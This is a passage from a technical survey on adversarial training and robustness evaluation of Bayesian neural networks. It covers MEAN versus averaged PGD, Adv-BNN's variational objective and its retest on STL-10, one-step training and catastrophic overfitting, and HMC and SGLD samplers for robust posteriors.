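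Results for stronger defences suggest that a handful of draws can be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a random defence that was not a BNN and found that raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a radius of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger radius, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.3 points. Averaged PGD also fooled Liu and colleagues' BNN more often than one-draw PGD did, even though both attacks ran for 150 steps.

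### MEAN compared with stronger attacks

Däubener and colleagues tested MEAN on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Each network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with a mean-field posterior and standard Gaussian priors. Training lasted 5 epochs on MNIST and 10 on FashionMNIST. The ordinary BNNs had clean accuracies of 95.6% and 72.0%, which are low for these datasets. Because the trained networks were so confident that the softmax gradients vanished, the attacks used a loss based on the gap between raw scores.

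MEAN attacked these BNNs about as effectively as FGSM averaged over five draws on MNIST and seven on FashionMNIST. It took 88 milliseconds per batch on MNIST, compared with 366 for FGSM, and 107 on FashionMNIST, compared with 700. MEAN was also stronger than ten-step PGD with one draw per step, and on FashionMNIST it matched PGD with two. PGD with more draws was stronger than MEAN.

Däubener and colleagues suggest that ten steps of one-draw PGD amount to sampling ten times from the posterior. Their results imply that this overstates the attack's strength, since it did worse than MEAN, which did only about as well as FGSM averaged over five to seven draws. Step size may be part of the reason, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius, whereas ten small steps with unreliable signs can leave many pixels well short of it.

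Running PGD on the posterior mean made the attack less effective because the adversarial examples overfitted to that one network. At the original image, the mean network's gradient approximates the average gradient fairly well. Further steps follow details of the mean network's loss surface that other draws don't share. FGSM avoids this overfitting because it takes only one step, and one-draw PGD avoids it by changing the weights at every step. Reusing the same ten draws throughout the attack would probably also cause some overfitting.

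### Training times, measured and predicted

For adversarial training, Däubener and colleagues converted each batch into adversarial examples with a probability of 0.3 and left the others clean. All the PGD attacks took ten steps. The last column of the table gives the average number of passes per weight update, which is $0.3 \times 100 + 1 = 31$ for PGD with ten draws.

| Training attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Passes per update |
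|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN | 134 s | 336 s | 1.3 |
| FGSM, 1 draw | 133 s | 341 s | 1.3 |
| FGSM, 5 draws | 169 s | 468 s | 2.5 |
| PGD, 1 draw | 220 s | 650 s | 4 |
| PGD, 2 draws | 304 s | 958 s | 7 |
| PGD, 5 draws | 592 s | 1,871 s | 16 |
| PGD, 10 draws | 1,067 s | 3,549 s | 31 |

They then attacked the trained networks using PGD with 5 and 15 draws per step. Training with MEAN gave about the same robustness as training with FGSM at any number of draws up to ten, or with PGD at one or two. Only PGD with five or ten draws was consistently better. Compared with PGD at two draws, MEAN reduced computation by a factor of 2.3 on MNIST and 2.9 on FashionMNIST at similar robustness. Compared with PGD at ten draws, it reduced computation by factors of about 8 and 11, but gave lower robustness. The comparison didn't include an adversarially trained point network, so the results don't show whether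 the BNNs were worth training.

The pass count predicts that training with ten-draw PGD should take 31/1.3, or about 24 times as long as training with MEAN. The measured ratios are much lower because a weight update took far longer than an attack gradient. For $M$ draws per step, straight lines fit the PGD training times well:

$$T_{\text{MNIST}} \approx 120 + 95M, \qquad T_{\text{FashionMNIST}} \approx 307 + 322M \ \text{seconds}.$$

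Each extra draw adds ten attack gradients to 30% of the batches, or three per update on average. One attack gradient per update therefore added about 32 seconds to the MNIST run. Everything apart from the attack took 120 seconds, as long as 3.8 attack gradients per update. The corresponding figure for FashionMNIST is 2.9. Counting an update as 3.8 or 2.9 attack gradients instead of one gives

$$\frac{30 + 3.8}{0.3 + 3.8} \approx 8.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{30 + 2.9}{0.3 + 2.9} \approx 10.3,$$

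close to the measured 8.0 and 10.6.

A weight update computes gradients for the mean and standard deviation of every weight, adds the distance from the prior and runs the optimiser. Loading the data is presumably also part of the fixed time. In Johnson and Rim's timings of point networks, a standard update took only about twice as long as an attack step, so the BNN's extra parameters and the software may both have added to the fixed time. If every batch were attacked, the fixed time would be a smaller share of the total. By the same estimates, ten-draw PGD would then take about 22 times as long as MEAN on MNIST and 27 times as long on FashionMNIST.

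### Free and one-step training

Researchers had meanwhile found ways to make adversarial training of point networks less expensive. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" adversarial training, which, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains, uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the change to the input:

```
δ ← 0
for each minibatch (x, y):
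    repeat m times:
        compute the gradients of L(w, x + δ, y) for w and δ together
        w ← w − η · (gradient for w)
        δ ← clip δ + ε · sign(gradient for δ) to the range −ε to ε
```

Every pass produces a weight update, so the attack adds almost no computation per update. Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total number of passes the same as in standard training. The search on each minibatch starts from the change $\delta$ found on the previous one.

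Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that this starting point was the main reason for the method's success. They went back to training on FGSM examples, which had failed against PGD, but started each attack from a random point within the radius. This took 2 passes per update and produced robustness comparable to that of PGD training.

Neither shortcut has kept up with multi-step training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same network, data and training schedule. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their averages over three runs include:

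| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Free training was about six points behind the best version of PGD on CIFAR-10 and similarly far behind on Tiny-ImageNet (13.5% against 19.8%). Newer one-step methods have closed most of this gap. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise, and LIET removes label information from the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET slightly outperformed PGD with averaged weights and took less than half the time.

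Results varied more between runs for FGSM with a random start, which had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, than for PGD with averaged weights, which had 0.15. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint that does best under PGD on held-out images, so its figures don't reflect any loss of robustness later in a run.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step training, robustness to PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while the network remains robust to the one-step attack used in training. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Random starts make it less likely but do not rule it out. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) notes that early remedies needed so much extra computation that some took as long as multi-step training.

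Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting in ResNet-18 networks trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 and took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0. The one-step attack had stopped finding harmful inputs, so the network was in effect training on clean data. A weak test can miss this failure, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

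Pan also kept a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore did little to return the weights to the average. To prevent collapse, Pan checks robustness on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if robustness has dropped too far. Combined with a more elaborate one-step method, this prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas half of the runs without resets collapsed. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

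*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, early in the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Penalising these examples prevents the collapse with little extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. These accounts are compatible, since each describes a different symptom of a network that has learned to recognise the training attack.

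### Whether the shortcuts work for BNNs

All the networks in the benchmark and in Pan's study are point networks, and there appears to be no published test of free training on a BNN. The method would be easy to adapt. If each repetition used a new weight draw, a single backward pass could update the means, the standard deviations and the change to the input. The change to the input would build up over many draws, as in one-draw PGD. But each step would use the noisy direction of a single draw, and on point networks free training is already weaker than PGD training.

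Däubener and colleagues trained BNNs with the one-step attacks FGSM and MEAN and report no collapse. But a collapse was unlikely, because 70% of the batches were clean and training ended after 5 or 10 epochs, whereas Pan's networks collapsed around epoch 20. Arce and colleagues also trained BNNs on one-step attacks, and these networks resisted PGD much better when the training attacks contained noise. That fits the benefit of random starts in point networks, but they compared only the finished networks, so it is unclear whether the network trained without noise collapsed or was never robust.

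Random weights might by themselves prevent a collapse, since they make the training attack less predictable, as a random start does. This protection would depend on the posterior staying wide, but training adjusts the standard deviations, and a BNN with very small ones behaves like a point network. The posterior mean does not offer the same safety as Pan's averaged weights, because gradient steps move it just as they move the weights of a point network, whereas Pan's weights are averaged over past updates.

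A BNN trained on one-step attacks would therefore need regular checks with a stronger attack, and these take more computation than for a point network. Testing 1,000 images with ten steps and ten draws per step takes 100,000 gradients on single images. An epoch of one-step training on 50,000 images takes the same number, so a check after every epoch would double the computation. Testing 100 images would add only 10%. The estimate would then have a standard error of about five points, but a fall from 45% to nearly zero would still be obvious.

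## Variational training on adversarial examples

The best-known adversarially trained BNN is Adv-BNN, which Liu and colleagues built from a mean-field posterior and one-draw PGD. In 2018 they reported that its accuracy under attack at moderate radii was 10 to 16 percentage points higher than that of an adversarially trained point network. Zimmermann repeated one of the tests in 2019 with averaged PGD and found almost no difference between the two networks.

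### One training step

Each weight in Adv-BNN has a mean $\mu$ and a number $s$ that sets its standard deviation, $\sigma = \exp(s)$. The exponential keeps the standard deviation positive whatever value $s$ takes. The prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. One update on a minibatch works as follows, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is the factor that weakens the prior term:

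```
x_adv ← x
repeat T times:
    w ← μ + exp(s) · (new Gaussian noise)
    g ← gradient of L(w, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv ← x_adv + (step size) · sign(g)
    x_adv ← clip x_adv to the range x − ε to x + ε
w ← μ + exp(s) · (new Gaussian noise)
loss ← L(w, x_adv, y) + (α / N) · KL(q ‖ p)
update μ and s along the gradient of the loss, with x_adv fixed
```

Liu and colleagues set $T = 10$, so an update uses eleven weight draws. The last draw has to be new because PGD partly adapts the input to the draws it has used, and reusing one of them would tend to overstate the average loss. A new draw is independent of the input, so its estimate of that loss is correct on average.

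Each weight adds the following amount to the distance from the prior:

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

If $g_w$ is the gradient of the data loss with respect to the sampled weight and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the gradients for the two parameters are

$$\mu:\;\; g_w + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad s:\;\; g_w\,\sigma\,\epsilon + \frac{\alpha}{N}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1\Big).$$

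On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used $\sigma_0 = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, with 50,000 training images. If a weight has $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.02$ and the noise is −1.2, the sampled weight is 0.276. If $g_w$ is 0.4, the gradient for $\mu$ is 0.4 from the data and 0.0024 from the prior, and the gradient for $s$ is −0.0096 from the data and about −0.00002 from the prior. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean falls to 0.296 and the standard deviation grows by about 0.01%. The prior's gradient for $s$ is hundreds of times smaller than the data gradient from one draw, but its effect accumulates over many steps, while the data gradient changes sign with the noise and mostly averages out.

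The method needs to draw weights repeatedly with little computation, which partly explains the choice of a mean-field posterior, where each draw takes one random number per weight. Liu and colleagues also considered stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that adds noise to ordinary gradient steps, but it produces only one sample per pass, and successive samples are correlated.

Adv-BNN doubles the number of parameters but adds little training time. It samples the weights only once per attack step, so each update takes 11 passes, the same number as for a point-estimate network.

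### A looser bound on the evidence

With $\alpha = 1$, Adv-BNN maximises

$$R(q) = \sum_i \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The minimum is inside the sum and outside the average, so this is the shared-input version of the worst case. The clean input lies within the radius, so the minimum is at most the clean value, and $R(q)$ is at most the ELBO. The ELBO is itself a lower bound on the evidence, $\log p(D)$, so Liu and colleagues describe their objective as an even looser lower bound.

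The gap between the evidence and the objective has two parts:

$$\log p(D) - R(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) + \sum_i G_i(q).$$

Here $G_i(q)$ is the amount by which the worst attack lowers the average log probability of the $i$-th label. Ordinary variational inference minimizes only the distance from the posterior, whereas Adv-BNN minimizes that distance plus the attack losses $G_i(q)$. Suppose one candidate distribution is at distance 3 from the posterior and has a total attack loss of 10, while another is at distance 6 and has a total attack loss of 2. The first has the better ELBO, but the second is better under Adv-BNN because its sum is 8 instead of 13.

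Feng and colleagues object that this departs from standard Bayesian inference. The training inputs change with the attack, so the solution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. The identity above supports this objection. It means that the spread of the weights no longer measures the uncertainty left by the clean data, but it isn't evidence about whether the network resists attack.

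### Weakening the prior term

The method is even harder to describe as Bayesian inference when $\alpha$ is below 1. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, but 1/50 on their 143-class subset of ImageNet and on STL-10, which has larger photographs and only 5,000 training images. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows that, in ordinary variational inference, multiplying the prior term by $T$ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$. With $\alpha = 1/50$, every training image therefore counts fifty times, as though STL-10 had 250,000 independent images.

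The objective then need not be a bound on the evidence, because weakening the prior term adds $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ to $R(q)$, which can raise the total above $\log p(D)$. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) makes the same point about BNNs without adversarial training, and adds that losing the bound makes it harder to choose between models. The "even looser" description is therefore guaranteed to be correct only for the CIFAR-10 setting.

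A smaller $\alpha$ also makes the weights less random. Setting the average gradient for $s$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{N h}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2},$$

where $h$ is the average second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight. Take $N = 5{,}000$, the prior standard deviation of 0.15 that Liu and colleagues used on STL-10, and an illustrative $h$ of 0.01. The weight's standard deviation is 0.103 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.020 with $\alpha = 1/50$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the spread of every weight that the data constrain disappears, and Adv-BNN becomes adversarial training of a point network.

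Researchers disagree about how serious this adjustment is. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) lists many variational BNNs with a weakened prior term and treats the practice as a problem that needs explaining. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) interprets the altered likelihood as a new one that assumes less noise in the data. In regression with Gaussian noise, $\alpha = 1/50$ corresponds to a noise variance fifty times smaller. In classification, the ratio between label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 grows from 1.5 to hundreds of millions. Normalizing the new probabilities also leaves a factor that must be absorbed into the prior, which makes the prior depend on the training inputs. This interpretation can preserve a Bayesian account of training on clean data, but not of Adv-BNN, because Adv-BNN's attacked inputs still depend on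 the posterior.

### What the mean-field approximation discards

A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights. In the earlier example of data on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and a network with output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but not the difference. The two weights therefore vary widely in opposite directions in the true posterior. Independent weights cannot do this because neither compensates for changes in the other, so varying one would change the sum.

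Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data add 99 to the inverse variance of each weight when the other is held fixed. Half the difference between the weights then has a standard deviation of 0.71 in the true posterior and 0.071 in the best mean-field approximation. The approximation removes nine tenths of the spread in the direction that no training input constrains. Random weights can hinder an attacker only if the draws differ in the directions the attacker can use.

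Adversarial training would reduce the difference between the two approximations. PGD moves inputs off the line, so the attacked data do constrain $w_1 - w_2$. Even a posterior with correlations would therefore narrow in that direction.

A mean-field Gaussian has a single peak, so it also loses separate modes, which are distant groups of weight settings that fit the data about equally well. Variational inference minimises a divergence that heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the peak usually settles on one mode. Particle methods can keep several modes, but their particles may all end up in the same one unless training keeps them apart.

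The main argument for accepting both losses is that a mean-field posterior needs less memory and computation than a richer one. For the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, a mean-field posterior requires 22 million numbers, while a full covariance matrix has about 60 trillion distinct entries, or 240 terabytes at four bytes each. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) still describes richer posteriors as typically too computationally demanding at scale.

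### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues tested their networks with 20 steps of one-draw PGD. They used VGG, an older image classifier design, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, and a smaller network for STL-10. The training radius was 8/256, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143.

| Dataset and test radius | Point network, adversarially trained | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 80.3% | 79.7% |
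| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10, clean | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10, 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10, 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143, clean | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143, 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

They explained the gains in terms of the loss gradient. To first order, adversarial training penalises the size of this gradient at the training images. On complex datasets the gradient stays large at test images, and they expected random weights to help reduce it there. They also found that a BNN without adversarial training behaved like an undefended network. Adversarial examples made on either network reduced the other's accuracy by about 85% as much as a direct attack did.

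Liu and colleagues' point network looks weak on CIFAR-10. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, adversarially trained an ordinary VGG16 that kept 49.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. At that radius, interpolating between Liu and colleagues' results gives about 37% for their point network and about 50% for Adv-BNN. The training schedules differed, and details of the architecture may have differed too, but a well-tuned point network seems able to match most of the reported gain, even without a stronger attack on the BNN.

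### The retest on STL-10

Zimmermann suspected that the original attack was too weak, so he reproduced the published STL-10 network's reported accuracy and then attacked it with 150 steps of averaged PGD. He also retuned the adversarial training of the point network and trained a second Adv-BNN on averaged PGD. Both BNNs averaged 40 draws per prediction.

| Network | Clean | One-draw PGD, 0.035 | Averaged PGD, 0.035 | Averaged PGD, 0.07 |
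|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point network, retuned | 53.9% | – | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged PGD | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The point network has no random weights to average over, so its figures come from ordinary PGD. At a radius of 0.035, retuning raised its accuracy by 3.2 points and averaging lowered Adv-BNN's by 7.3. Together, these changes account for all of Adv-BNN's original ten-point lead. Running the one-draw attack for longer did not expose the weakness. Liu and colleagues saw accuracy level off after about 20 steps and concluded that the attack was strong enough. But with a fixed step size, noisy steps can keep moving around a good adversarial example without settling on it, so a plateau does not show that the attack has found the worst input.

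After training on averaged PGD, the BNN was 0.6 points more accurate than the point network at a perturbation size of 0.035 and 2.6 points more accurate at 0.07. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, so the choice of images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points. This could explain the 0.6-point lead but not the 2.6-point lead, though Zimmermann cautions that the small advantage may come from the choice of settings. The BNN also needed more computation than the point network, but his comment does not give the number of draws per training step.

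The original Adv-BNN compares slightly better with the retuned point network when clean accuracy is included. At 0.035 it matched the point network under attack and classified six percentage points more of the clean images correctly. Retuning had lowered the point network's clean accuracy by nine points, a loss that a comparison of robust accuracy alone leaves out.

Zimmermann tested only one dataset because he found problems in the published code for the other two, and the 14-point gap on CIFAR-10 was never checked in the same way. His attack also averaged the gradients of separate draws, which is generally weaker than attacking the averaged prediction, so 30.3% may still be too high. Feng and colleagues mention one other attempt, from 2021, in which Uchendu and colleagues trained BNNs directly on adversarial examples and saw small improvements.

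### Training on random attacks

Arce and colleagues also train a mean-field posterior, but they draw the attacks from a distribution. Their simplified objective gives successful attacks more influence than the exact ELBO does, and they quantify the difference in their supplement. If the true label has a probability of 0.9 under one sampled attack and 0.1 under another, the gradient of the exact ELBO gives 90% of the weight to the first attack, which failed, while the simplified objective weights the two equally.

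The proportion of clean training data also affects accuracy. When the BNN trained only on attacks generated by a separate neural network, its accuracy on MNIST was 59% on clean images and 47% under PGD. When half the training inputs were clean, these figures rose to 96% and 60%. Adv-BNN trains only on attacked inputs.

In a test of predicting buildings' energy needs, PGD raised the undefended BNN's typical error from 2.32 to 8.55. Training on a mixture of random attacks limited the error to 2.93, compared with 6.26 when training on deterministic one-step attacks. This comparison also includes no point network.

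### Correlated and low-rank weights

Jin and colleagues account for correlations between weights in adversarial training with a modest amount of computation. They use a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that matrix has about 69 billion entries. They approximate it by combining two 512-by-512 matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from second derivatives at its outputs. Their training penalty uses only the input matrix.

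On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.1% and under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3%. Each epoch took 368 seconds instead of 309. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 9.6 points to 6.4, the kind of improvement Liu and colleagues had hoped to get from random weights. Stronger penalties lowered AutoAttack accuracy below the baseline.

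This is still a point network, since it predicts with one setting of its weights. The penalty also pushes the correlations towards zero, which makes the independence assumption more accurate but does not train a posterior that can represent dependence. The method shows that a network can benefit from statistics of random weights without sampling weights in the attack or at prediction time. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) also starts from random weights and expands the training objective as a Taylor series around them.

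Learning the correlations is feasible on a small scale. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) injects Gaussian noise with covariance $LL^\top$ and trains the triangular matrix $L$ by backpropagation. For 512 noisy values, $L$ has about 131,000 entries. Its size grows quadratically with the number of values, so this approach could not cover all the weights of ResNet-18.

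A low-rank posterior saves memory by representing a large weight matrix with much smaller ones. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports 19.5 times fewer parameters than a full Bayes by Backprop network, with accuracy still above 97%. However, its draws disagreed less, with epistemic uncertainty of 0.08 to 0.10, against 0.12 for the full version. These are calibration measurements on ordinary data. Under attack, less disagreement would make one-draw PGD more reliable but also leave the BNN closer to a point network. Having fewer parameters would not reduce the number of passes, so the saving would be mostly in memory.

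### Dropout and function-space inference

Monte Carlo dropout would be easy to train adversarially. It needs no second parameter per weight, and using a new random dropout pattern at each attack step would keep the count at 11 passes. Function-space inference would take more passes. In *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023) measure the distance from the prior on the network's predictions at a chosen set of inputs. They fit a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities) to the predictions of several weight draws. The weight update needs several draws because the variation in predictions can't be estimated from one. With ten draws in the update and one in each of ten attack steps, the count would be 20 passes.

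Lin and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary images and reported that they were more robust than networks with priors on the weights. However, the function-space network that Feng and colleagues trained without adversarial examples failed under PGD.

Combining the two would require deciding what the network should do with an attacked input. Lin and colleagues obtained more cautious predictions on rotated digits by adding rotated images to the set of inputs on which they compare the network with a uniform prior. Adding adversarial examples to that set would likewise push the network towards uncertainty on them, whereas adversarial training pushes it towards the correct label with high confidence. There appears to be no published comparison of dropout, low-rank and function-space posteriors trained on the same adversarial examples.

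## Sampling and particle methods for the robust posterior

Samplers and particle methods represent the robust posterior with a set of complete weight settings, so they are not restricted to a mean-field Gaussian. HMC is the most accurate of these methods, but it needs far too much computation when every gradient requires an attack. Researchers have therefore used rougher samplers and small sets of particles, some of which reportedly achieve higher robust accuracy than Adv-BNN.

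### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with an attack in every gradient

HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. For the per-draw robust posterior, the height of the landscape is

$$U(w) = -\log p(w) + \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i + \delta, y_i),$$

so low ground corresponds to high probability. Each proposal starts with a random velocity $v$ and follows the ball in small "leapfrog" steps of size $\eta$:

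$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

Exact motion would keep the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\|v\|^2$ constant, but finite steps let it drift. The sampler therefore accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$ and otherwise keeps the old weights. With this correction, the distribution of the samples approaches the exact target as the run gets longer.

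HMC needs hundreds of proposals, and every leapfrog step within a proposal needs a new gradient over the whole training set. In the worked example, each gradient takes 391 batches with 11 passes each, so a proposal with 100 leapfrog steps takes 430,100 passes. Adversarially training a point network for 100 epochs takes the same number.

Even 100 leapfrog steps per sample is an optimistic estimate. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on CIFAR-10 without attacks and used 70,248 steps per sample. They recommend simulating each trajectory for a time equal to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. That time was 0.70, and they used steps of 0.00001. The average acceptance probability was 72% at that step size, 22% with steps ten times larger and 12.5% with steps 50 times larger. Covering the same time in 100 steps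 would require steps about 700 times larger than theirs.

The full HMC run by Izmailov and colleagues had three chains of 290 proposals each, on a small residual network and 40,960 training images. They spread it over 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's processors for machine learning, and put the total computation at more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Adding a ten-step attack to every gradient computation would multiply this by 11, to the equivalent of about half a million adversarial training runs in the worked example. The researchers present HMC as a tool for studying posteriors, not as a practical method.

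Their results also give a reason to doubt that approximating the posterior more closely makes a network more robust. HMC had the best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, ahead of an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, it did worst of all the methods, and under heavy corruption a single ordinary network beat it. This evidence is indirect, because random corruption is much weaker than an attack and the experiments used ordinary posteriors rather than robust ones.

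### An inexact attack and the accept-or-reject step

The correction in HMC depends on computing $U(w)$ accurately, but PGD only finds a lower bound on each maximum. If PGD falls short by a total of $e(w)$ over the training set, the sampler uses $U(w) - e(w)$ instead, and its target becomes proportional to $q^*(w)\,e^{e(w)}$. This shifts probability toward weights that are not robust but for which PGD fails to find the strongest attacks.

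Small search errors matter because they add up over the training set. Suppose the search underestimates the loss per image by 0.0001 more at the proposed weights than at the current ones. Over 50,000 images the difference adds up to 5, which inflates the acceptance ratio by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150.

Random starting points add noise to the comparison. If the loss PGD reaches on each image has a standard deviation of 0.01 across random starts, the difference between two evaluations of $U$ has a standard deviation of about 3.2. An error of that size multiplies or divides the acceptance ratio by more than 20. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation partly because it would have added the same kind of noise to the log-density and its gradient.

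Reusing the same starting points for every evaluation removes the noise and gives the sampler a definite target again. That target is still wrong, because it puts extra probability on weights that the attack fails to break. Linear regression avoids this problem because its worst input has a formula, which is why Sabanayagam and colleagues could use HMC there.

### Stochastic-gradient samplers

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) gives up the correction and the full-dataset gradient. It takes an ordinary minibatch step and adds noise:

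$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\hat g$ estimates $\nabla U$ from one minibatch, scaled up to the size of the training set. The weights stay fixed while PGD attacks the minibatch, so the method fits the per-draw robust posterior and each update takes 11 passes, as in adversarial training of a point network.

SGLD takes a lot of compute because it needs many updates. Izmailov and colleagues ran one SGLD chain for 10,000 epochs to collect 900 samples. That is 100 times as long as the run in the worked example, and the ratio stays the same if both runs include an attack. Their HMC run was about 6,000 times as long as their SGLD chain.

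However, the samples are biased, because minibatch noise adds to the noise that the sampler injects on purpose and no accept-or-reject step removes the resulting error. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, report that these samplers are often sensitive to minibatch size and gradient noise. In tests without adversarial inputs, their proposed variant stayed stable where SGLD failed. An attack that sometimes fails would add a systematic error to the gradient, which better handling of noise would not remove.

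### Sampling the attacks as well as the weights

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, replaced the search for the worst input with a second sampler. Their attacker draws an altered training set $\tilde D$, and their learner draws weights that fit it:

$$p(\tilde D \mid w, D) \propto \exp\{L(\tilde D; w) - \kappa\, c(\tilde D, D)\}, \qquad p(w \mid \tilde D) \propto \exp\{-L(\tilde D; w)\}\, p(w).$$

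$L(\tilde D; w)$ is the total loss on the altered data, $c$ measures how far the inputs have moved, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty for moving them. The inputs are not confined to a fixed radius. If $c$ is the squared distance and the loss has a constant slope $g$ in the input, the altered input follows a Gaussian with mean $x + g/(2\kappa)$ and variance $1/(2\kappa)$ in each input dimension. A smaller $\kappa$ therefore makes the attacks stronger and more random.

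The algorithm alternates between the two draws. Study notes by seunghan96, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, describe the practical version, which applies SGLD to a minibatch of inputs and then an adaptive Langevin sampler to the weights. Taking ten input steps for each weight step again requires 11 passes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also samples attacks, using Langevin dynamics to draw adversarial examples from a distribution concentrated around the solutions of the attacker's problem.

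In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu reported that their method beat existing adversarial training methods on FashionMNIST and traffic-sign recognition. The published NeurIPS reviews, which concern the submitted manuscript, are more reserved. One reviewer called the method slightly better than the baselines. Another saw little advantage in two of the plots and slightly worse results at small attack sizes. The experiments used five samples, and Ye and Zhu expected more samples to help, but the first reviewer asked for results to support this. A third reviewer thought the results impossible to reproduce because several of the algorithm's settings seemed to be missing.

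### Why the two distributions do not fit together

Alternating draws of this kind are called Gibbs sampling, and they are valid when both distributions are conditionals of one joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove that these two are not. If a joint distribution existed, the learner's rule would force it to have the form

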